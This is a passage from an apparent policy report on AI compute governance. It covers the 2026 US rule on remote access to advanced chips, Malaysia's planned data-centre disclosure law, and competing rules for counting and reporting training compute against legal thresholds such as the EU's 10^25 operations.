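The proposal did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping to domestic customers who used compute on the scale of frontier models, since a dangerous model could as easily come from an American company. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators moved in this direction with S. 5616, a bill that would have created an AI safety office in the Commerce Department and required the owners of "covered data centers" to report and to know their customers. In an outline published that April, four of the five senators had proposed that companies renting out large amounts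 of computing hardware report heavy use and vet their customers, especially foreign ones. The bill expired when that Congress ended in early January 2025, about two weeks after its introduction.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The next reporting duties for compute providers came from export controls and had a narrower purpose. Since October 2023, American rules had stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, even for use in a third country, but many companies understood that renting the chips was still allowed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China.

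On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, before the bureau had considered public comments. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule requires a licence for supplying advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing capacity. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

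The set amount is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance, or TPP, is the bureau's rating for a single chip. It equals the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. National Law Review converts the line into hardware:

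| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack of 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This threshold is low, equivalent to about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. That is less than 1 per cent of the capacity at which the executive order's reporting duty for clusters began. It is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy without a licence. The Commerce Department never enforced that rule, and the new rule repeals it.

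The line measures the capacity that a data centre makes available to restricted companies, regardless of how they use it. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would be above the line, although at 30 per cent utilisation the chips would perform only about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. If it rented 700 H100s for two years, it would stay below the line and could train a model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. A licence application under this rule therefore can't replace a report of training compute. The bureau probably chose capacity because a supplier can establish it before shipping anything, whereas nobody knows the training total until later.

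### Who has to ask whom

Most of the information the rule requires passes between companies. A supplier must obtain details of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers, and must be able to give these details to the bureau. In the terms of *Governing Through the Cloud*, this is closer to record keeping than to reporting.

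The rule makes it risky for a supplier not to ask data centres for information. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. Even when no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change of use might require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

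A data centre operator also has to know something about its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists the indirect arrangements that the bureau intends to cover. An unrestricted customer is covered if it is training an AI model (a "Super Intelligence" model, in the rule's terms) for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or supplying a model to a restricted company. For example, an operator in Japan might rent 800 H100s to a local developer that sells a model to a firm in Shanghai. The operator would have to learn about that sale to know whether it needs a licence, but its contract with the developer may give it no right to ask. The law firm therefore expects that some companies will have to renegotiate their contracts.

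An operator that splits the chips between buildings still needs the licence if the sites count as "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule is unclear on whether to add up the capacity given to separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would have 6.3 million TPP apiece, which is below the threshold, but 12.7 million together, which is above it. A cautious operator would add them together, which requires a running total across all its sites and customers.

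The licence requirement doesn't apply when a data centre supplies computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The supplier still has to file a report with the bureau to use this exception, and the exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content.

### Data centres that already have the chips

The rule also applies to hardware delivered before it existed. If a data centre starts using chips already on site to serve restricted companies above the threshold, the bureau treats that change as a new transfer, which needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if someone else imported the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) finds no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies.

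Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then isn't enough, so operators depend on how quickly the bureau decides. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data centre whose application is still pending at the deadline. The rule also doesn't specify what the bureau will look for when it reviews each application on its merits.

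The rule doesn't define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect anything above 12 million TPP to qualify, and other firms read the rule similarly. On that reading, an operator that has never counted its Chinese customers' capacity has three months to count it, trace those customers' ownership and get a decision from the US government.

### What the monthly reports contain

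The rule's one regular report to the government concerns shipments of chips to five countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a raised risk that buyers will divert them. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided that the supplier files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the contents:

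- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's export-control classification, name and stock number
- its TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction

Each report is due by the first business day of the following month. If a supplier ships 100 GB200 racks to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary in March 2027, the bureau should know by 1 April that the subsidiary was sent 7,200 chips with a combined TPP of about 259 million. A&O Shearman says the exporter files the report, so the cloud company may have nothing to submit.

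These reports could give the bureau a growing inventory of the chips that American companies install in the five countries. They omit chip-hours, training totals and chips that arrived before the rule took effect. They may also omit cloud customers. An "end user" in export law is normally whoever receives and uses the goods, which here would be the cloud company. But elsewhere in the rule the bureau describes a company that rents computing capacity as a "remote end user", so a cautious supplier might ask whether it must list the largest tenants it knows of. If the supplier doesn't have to list them, the bureau will know where an American company's chips are but will have to ask who is using them.

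### Does existing law cover remote access?

WilmerHale doubts that the bureau clearly has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau's published advice had been that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't ship goods, software or technology to the user. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That bill would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled hardware that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House has passed it, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), but it has not become law.

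The bureau maintains that it is still regulating hardware. Exporting or transferring a chip requires a licence, and the rental matters because it is how the buyer will use the chip. The rule describes this as "a logical extension of existing controls", in a passage that The Vanguard USA (2026) relays from TechCrunch. Export law commonly attaches conditions to how a buyer will use goods, so the argument seems strong for a supplier that ships new chips to a data centre it knows will serve a Chinese company. It seems weaker for chips that have been in the same building since 2024. To regulate those, the bureau has to count signing a new customer as a "transfer", even though the chips stay in place and have the same owner.

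The bureau's 2023 rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau now says this phrase always covered a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Data centre operators that relied on the earlier advice when they took on a large Chinese tenant in 2024 may find this more alarming than the new rule. National Law Review openly mocks the claim that the prohibition had existed all along.

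None of this covers data centres in the United States. A chip installed in Virginia has never been exported, so the November rule doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents it. Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have required providers to check the identity of such customers and report their largest training runs, but not to obtain a licence. The government has therefore done more to control rentals in Malaysia than to collect information about rentals in the United States.

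Congress may settle part of the dispute in the annual defence bill. In early December 2026, the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to include three chip measures, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. That would give the restriction a firmer basis, at least for the chips it covers. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, but negotiators removed a chip measure from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

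The Chip Security Act, also in the package, would direct Commerce to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But that same week, Nvidia said it would require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for American government audits. Location data could confirm that the chips in a monthly report had stayed in Malaysia, but it could not show who was renting them.

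### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia has begun to prepare its own reporting requirement for data centres. On 12 November 2026, four days before the American rule came out, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced that operators would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He also wants to know where each data centre is and which operators and large cloud companies are behind it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the national news agency, reports that the government will put the requirement into law. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the law is still under consideration.

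Johari later narrowed the plan, saying that operators would have to declare only chips that fall under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it, so Malaysian operators will probably face the American licence deadline in February before Malaysia has its own disclosure law.

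Customer information may be the hardest part to collect. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China and said it would gather them over time under the new requirements. An analyst at MBSB Research said that operators had never had to disclose this information and that most are bound by confidentiality agreements. He also said that colocation companies, which provide the building, power and cooling for other firms' chips, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. A Malaysian colocation operator could count the racks in its halls, but the tenant that owns the chips would have to name the customers.

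Electricity figures might help the ministry notice when an operator's chip imports don't match its activity. A site that has declared thousands of chips but draws almost no power may have sent them elsewhere. This is a concern for Malaysia because Johari said that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them. Electricity figures are much less reliable for counting a site's AI chips, which Tom's Hardware, in a comment relayed by The Vanguard USA, judged "virtually impossible" from power consumption alone. Johari had not said whether operators would also have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

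## What should count towards a reported training total?

Two engineers could correctly calculate the training total of the same model and get figures that differ by half if they used different methods or disagreed about which work to include. The difference matters most for a model close to a compute threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, thought the lack of a standard counting method mattered little, because compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 15 per cent difference between two counts amounts to about five weeks of growth. A difference that small is unimportant to researchers who follow long-term trends, but it matters to a regulator who has to decide whether the law covers a particular model. A developer near the threshold can gain a lot by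 choosing the lower count.

### Calculating from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on a token takes a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights.) In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so it needs two operations. The backward pass needs about four, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because each layer has to calculate the error with respect to both its weights and its inputs. Each of those calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. Together this makes six operations per parameter per token:

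training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training data counts each time the model processes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

The six is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, puts the multiplier between 5 and 8 and uses 6 as its baseline. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. This is usually negligible, but may matter when a developer trains a model on very long documents.

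A bigger error is possible with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, the formula should count only the active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, therefore estimates its training at 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, about 31 times as much, and would wrongly put the model far above the EU threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, so it defines the parameter count as the total. A developer that used this definition for a mixture-of-experts model would make this mistake.

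Compute for reinforcement learning has to be calculated differently, because generating attempts takes only forward passes and the developer may train on only some of them. With 100 billion active parameters, generating a trillion tokens of attempts takes 2 × 10²³ operations, and training on all of them takes another 6 × 10²³. If the developer trains on only a tenth of the attempts, generating the full set takes over three times as much computation as the training. A developer that applied the usual formula only to its training tokens would then miss most of the computation.

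### Calculating from the hardware

The other method, used in the earlier estimate for GPT-4, multiplies chip time by peak speed and utilisation, so it requires no knowledge of the model.

Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, used it to check an Italian language model against the EU thresholds. They trained the model on Nvidia A100 chips, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and calculated each stage separately:

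| Stage | Chip-hours | Average utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Long-context training | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varied, well below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | About 250,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

The result depends heavily on utilisation. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its examples. At that rate, the same chip-hours would give about 1.4 × 10²³ operations. This is above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, whereas the measured figure is below it.

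As a check, the model-based formula with 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens gives 4.5 × 10²² operations, about a fifth less than the hardware figure. The two results are fairly close, but the methods are not fully independent, because Ciarfaglia and colleagues measured "model FLOPs utilisation", which engineers normally calculate by counting the operations that the model's design requires and dividing by the chips' peak.

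Utilisation can also be measured in other ways. A measurement of everything the chips execute would include repeated calculations, which model FLOPs utilisation leaves out. Some monitoring tools report the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, which can be close to 100 per cent even when the chip is running far below its peak speed. The Commission's formula uses the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure, so a developer should say which one it used.

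In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it has enough information, because outsiders usually have to guess the hardware's utilisation. It puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 per cent. A developer knows its own model's design and the number of tokens, so counting from the model should also be more accurate for its ordinary pre-training. The hardware method is better for irregular work, such as reinforcement learning with several models running at once, if the developer measured utilisation at each stage. But Epoch AI found that profilers, which engineers use to count operations, can be very inaccurate. Some count a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, while chip makers count two, which could halve the total.

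A compute provider can normally use only the hardware method. It can apply this method to its billing data, a practice Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting".

### Three sets of rules

Whichever method a developer uses, it has to decide what to include. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, from May 2024, proposes a fairly narrow count. The Forum is an association of major AI companies, so it represents firms that governments would regulate. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a much broader count, saying the Forum's rules would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They also have ties to one side of the debate. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funds Casper and Bailey through fellowships.

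The Commission's guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Count all operations equally | No rule | Count all operations equally |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Count | Leave out if they helped only by teaching people something |
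| Failed runs and experiments | Leave out discarded versions; no rule on other research | Count those in the model's development; basic research is a grey area | Leave out exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data |
| Synthetic data | No rule | Count, except free and open data from others | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data is public |
| Post-training | No explicit rule, but apparently count | Count | Count |
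| Safety work | No rule | Leave out if its only purpose and effect is to reduce risks to society | Leave out tests, count training |
| Permitted error | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5% | Reasonable estimates, with no set limit | 30% of the reported estimate |

If all precisions count equally, an 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one. The Forum's reason is that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches to 8-bit could finish the same run in about half the chip-hours without changing its training total. If it uses the hardware method, it would have to calculate with the chip's 8-bit peak, because the 16-bit peak could give half the correct total.

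To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, the computation rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight, a third more. The Forum leaves the repeats out because they don't make the model more capable, and this seems right if the total is meant to indicate capability. Otherwise, two developers could train identical models and the one with less memory would report a higher figure. Casper and colleagues would count the repeats because the developer did perform them, and their rule is easier to check against the hardware.

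### Discarded branches and experiments

Developers often train several versions of a model, known as branches, and continue with only one. The Forum would leave the others out of the total because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer who trains several models and picks the best has used all of them to get its result. They also expect developers to move work into whichever category doesn't count.

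The Commission's general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It makes an exception for compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as a research project that leads to a better training technique. A discarded branch would probably fit that exception if engineers looked at the results and changed their plans. If the developer merges a branch's weights into the final model, the compute for that branch counts.

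The exception is harder to apply when software makes the choice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of the same name, describes an automated search that made many slightly different versions of a model, scored each one and proposed the next changes to try. The improvement came through a search algorithm and not only through lessons people learned, so the Commission's exception may not apply. The same question will come up more often as AI systems run more experiments themselves.

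The Commission's treatment of discarded data also seems to conflict with its exception for discarded branches. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the best 10. That reasoning would apply equally to a developer that trains five versions of a model and releases the best.

On the other hand, counting every experiment would make the total much less informative about any one model. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, so adding the rest could have made its models' totals several times higher. OpenAI would also have had to decide how to divide the compute for experiments that helped more than one model. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to find a good learning rate, then uses that rate in three models. It could add the full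 amount to each model's total, a third to each, or all of it to the first. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable and rely on developers to explain their choices.

A failed run is easier to assign, because the developer usually knows which model it was for. If a run crashes and restarts from a copy saved six hours earlier, the lost six hours contribute nothing to the final model. Casper and colleagues would still count those hours. The Forum and the Commission probably would not, although neither mentions crashes. If the hours are excluded, a developer using the hardware method has to subtract them from its logs. The model-based formula omits them automatically, provided the developer counts each token only once.

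### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Generating it takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The Commission excludes this compute from the total if the data is publicly accessible, since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The exemption is practical for a developer that finds the data on the internet, but as worded it also covers data that the developer generated and published itself. A company just above the threshold could therefore reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data.

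Casper and colleagues exempt open resources that a developer gets for free from others. They suggest regulators might still count anything the same developer released shortly before work on the new model began, for example within the previous six months. This would stop a company from publishing a partly trained model and then restarting its count from zero.

The rules differ more on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The Commission counts the computation used to generate the teacher's outputs if they aren't public, but not the computation used to train the teacher, which Casper and colleagues do count. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 4 × 10²³ to generate data with it, and trains a student on that data with 5 × 10²⁴. The student's total is 5.4 × 10²⁴ under the Commission's rules, about half the threshold, and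 5.5 × 10²⁵ under Casper and colleagues' rules, more than five times the threshold.

Casper and colleagues give the real example of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. They say this figure was misleading because the developer had improved the model by distillation from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and had left out the cost of training R1. A reasonable defence of the Commission's rule is that the teacher model has its own training total and may come under the law separately. This defence is weaker if the company never releases the teacher.

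### Post-training and safety work

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that the known relationships between compute and performance describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the compute (14 per cent in the largest case that they knew of, apart from a small robotics model), and that measuring every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. For EngGPT2 the share was still under 1 per cent. But Heim and Koessler wrote before developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, and excluding it could now leave out a substantial part of a leading model's training compute. They acknowledged that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

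The Commission, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all count post-training. The Forum seems to as well, though it doesn't say so directly, because it discusses "post-trained" variants that exceed a threshold. It tries to limit the work of reporting by asking developers to report only the best variant of each foundation model every six months.

Even with a rule to count post-training, it is unclear whether some of the computation counts. In *Thomson*'s reinforcement learning, other language models judged each answer, sometimes with several calls per attempt. The Commission says developers need not count the computation used to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say whether they should count the computation used to run one. The scores directly affect what the model being trained learns, so under the general rule developers should probably count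 it.

Counting safety training towards the total could discourage developers from doing it. A developer with a total of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations could exceed the EU threshold by using another 2 × 10²³ to train its model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission would count that training because it changes the model's parameters, but wouldn't count evaluations or red-teaming. Casper and colleagues would also exempt the training, provided it reduces risks to society without making the model more capable.

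This exemption would be difficult to police. *Thomson*'s developers trained it to follow a written constitution when answering questions about contested political topics, and penalised it for refusing to engage. This training may reduce the risk of biased answers, but it also makes the model more useful to customers. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, a developer exempting such training would have to justify the decision in writing, and an auditor could reject it.

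### A count near the European threshold

Imagine a model with 100 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × (100 billion) × (13 trillion) = 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer spends another 1.0 × 10²⁴ on post-training and 0.9 × 10²⁴ on private synthetic data, enough to generate 4.5 trillion tokens with a model of the same size. It also spends 1.5 × 10²⁴ on branches that its engineers study and then discard. The table gives the results in units of 10²⁴ operations:

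| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Post-training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic data | 0 or 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discarded branches | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8.8 or 9.7 | 9.7 | 11.2 |

The total is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the discarded branches and 1.12 × 10²⁵ with them, so counting them puts the model over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Even if all the post-training qualified for the safety exemption, Casper and colleagues' count would still be over the threshold, at 1.02 × 10²⁵. Their count would rise by another 2.6 × 10²⁴ if the chips had repeated every forward pass during pre-training to save memory.

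The Commission's 30 per cent error margin is larger than the gap between these totals. Applied to 9.7 × 10²⁴, it gives a range from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵, so a developer could in good faith report a total below the threshold when the true total was above it. The Forum's 5 per cent limit isn't directly comparable, because it covers only simplifications in the calculation, such as leaving out minor parts of the model, and not the uncertainty in the whole estimate.

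The assumed utilisation can affect the total as much as the choice of rules. At 35 per cent utilisation, the pre-training run would take about 6.26 million H100 chip-hours. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and used Epoch AI's typical utilisation range would estimate between 6.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.11 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training alone. The Forum briefly describes the hardware method as multiplying chip-days by peak operations and doesn't mention utilisation. That calculation would give 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A figure calculated this way is useful mainly for ruling models out, because a model can't have crossed the threshold if its chips couldn't have reached it at full speed.

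The broader count is also harder to predict, because a developer plans its pre-training months ahead but doesn't know how many branches it will discard. If the law used Casper and colleagues' rules, this company might have started out expecting a total below 10²⁵ and found out near the end that it needed to notify the Commission.

### Itemised reports

Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemised report that an auditor can check. The report would explain how the developer counted compute and justify each estimate and exemption. In the example, the developer would list the 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for discarded branches separately. It would also identify any post-training it left out as safety work and explain why that training didn't make the model more capable.

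The main advantage of itemising is that regulators could recalculate the total under another rule. A single figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ can't be compared with one from a developer that included its branches. This is a practical problem because the Commission itself uses two definitions. To assess whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer adds up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". If the developer in the example used the narrower definition in its technical documentation, it would have to exclude the compute used for synthetic data, and the figure would be 8.8 × 10²⁴ or less. An itemised report would show which items accounted for the difference.

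The Commission already expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so part of this work is unavoidable in Europe. The rest may take a small developer little work. Ciarfaglia and colleagues fitted their stage-by-stage account, including utilisation and cost, into less than a page.

A large company would find this harder because it might run thousands of experiments on a shared pool of chips. It would need to label each job with a model and a purpose when the job starts, since sorting them out a year later could take weeks of engineers' time. Some jobs would have several purposes, and an auditor would need enough technical knowledge to question the labels. Casper and colleagues don't estimate how much work any of this would take. A rule could reduce that work by requiring full detail only from developers whose broadest plausible total comes near a threshold,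 and letting the others submit a simple upper estimate.

### A separate threshold for cost

Casper and colleagues also want a cost threshold alongside the compute threshold, with either one enough to trigger legal duties. They reason that a developer can trade computation for spending. Machine-generated data takes a lot of computation but is fairly cheap, while data from human experts can be very expensive and takes almost no computation. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold could buy more human data, but its spending might then exceed the cost threshold.

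Cost would also help when a developer pays to query another company's model and can't find out how much compute the queries used, because the developer would still have an invoice. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the compute from the market price, as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act's combined test of company spending and revenue, this one would look only at the cost of developing one model.

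The definition of cost still needs work. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour and hardware purchases from development. A developer that bought expert data from a contractor would presumably count what it paid, but one that employed the same experts directly might not have to count their salaries. A company that owns its chips would also have to put a price on using them, and might choose a low one.

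Differences in rental prices are a problem for cost thresholds too. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, using a price they called rather optimistic, $1.80 per H100-hour. At the price and utilisation assumed earlier for GPT-4, the same run would cost about $52 million. A $20 million threshold would therefore cover a developer paying the higher amount but not one paying the lower amount for the same computation.

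Falling prices would also weaken a fixed cost threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the same money would buy about four times as much computation after four years. Casper and colleagues want regulators to revisit both thresholds and the counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months. Frequent changes would keep the rules up to date, but a long training run might start under one set of rules and finish under another.

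## Who should report when several organisations contribute to one model?

Many models are built by more than one organisation, and each organisation may hold records that the others can't see. A law could require the original developer to report everything, each organisation to report only what it added, or the last organisation to report the cumulative total. The table shows what a regulator would learn under each rule in four invented cases.

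| Case | Original developer reports everything | Each reports what it added | Last one reports the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations to an open-weight model of 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵, because the developer doesn't know about the addition | 3 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵, if the firm can learn the original figure |
| A customer's fine-tuning job adds 10²⁰ to a closed model of 3 × 10²⁵ | Both figures, from the developer's own logs | 3 × 10²⁵ and the customer's estimate of its job | The customer's estimate of both |
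| A student model takes 5 × 10²⁴ and learns from another company's teacher of 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵, because the teacher's developer can't see the student's training | 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁵, if the student's developer can learn the teacher's figure |
| Two partners each contribute 6 × 10²⁴ to a joint model | Unclear, since neither partner came first | 6 × 10²⁴ twice | 1.2 × 10²⁵, if the partners share their records |

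Adding up cumulative totals counts the same computation more than once. If ten firms each modified the open-weight model and reported 3.5 × 10²⁵, their reports would add up to 3.5 × 10²⁶, although the computation actually used was only 8 × 10²⁵. This would badly inflate any estimate of how much computation a country's developers had used. But a regulator deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold does need the cumulative figure. Separate reports can serve both purposes if each firm reports only its own computation and names the model it built on, because the regulator can then calculate the cumulative figure itself.

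### Modifying an open-weight model

When a model's weights are open, the original developer can't report all the compute used, and whoever modifies the model may be unable to report the total. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't settle which of them has to comply after a modification, or what makes a modified model a new one.

The European Commission tried to fill this gap in its guidelines. An organisation that modifies a model becomes the modified model's "provider", the Act's term for the organisation legally responsible for it, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier that can't be expected to know the original model's training compute,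 and can't estimate it, should instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

For an original model of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the test works like this:

| Operations added | Cumulative total | Responsible if the original figure is known (line at 1 × 10²⁵)? | Responsible if it is unknown (line at 3.3 × 10²⁴)? |
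|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

The firm that adds 5 × 10²⁴ operations takes on legal duties only because it doesn't know the original figure. Not knowing can lower the threshold much more for a model without systemic risk. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, not knowing this lowers the threshold from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², a factor of about 90.

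The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same data takes more computation on a larger model. Under the formula of six operations per parameter per token, the parameter count cancels out, because a modification normally leaves it unchanged. For ordinary training, the test therefore depends only on the number of tokens. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would cross the threshold after 5 trillion.

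Few modifiers use anywhere near that much compute. Adding 10²⁵ operations would cost tens of millions of dollars at the chip prices used earlier. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, modifiers typically specialise a model for one sector or function before building it into their own system. The Commission describes its test as primarily forward-looking.

A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own modification. In this example the original model has systemic risk, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage the modified model's risks. The notification must give the compute that triggered it, to two significant figures. For the largest modification in the table, this presumably means 1.2 × 10²⁵, not the cumulative 4.2 × 10²⁵. In effect, the EU requires each organisation to report what it added, but exempts most additions.

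Exempt additions can build up. Three firms in succession could each add 9 × 10²⁴ operations to the model, raising its total from 3 × 10²⁵ to 5.7 × 10²⁵, without any of them exceeding the threshold.

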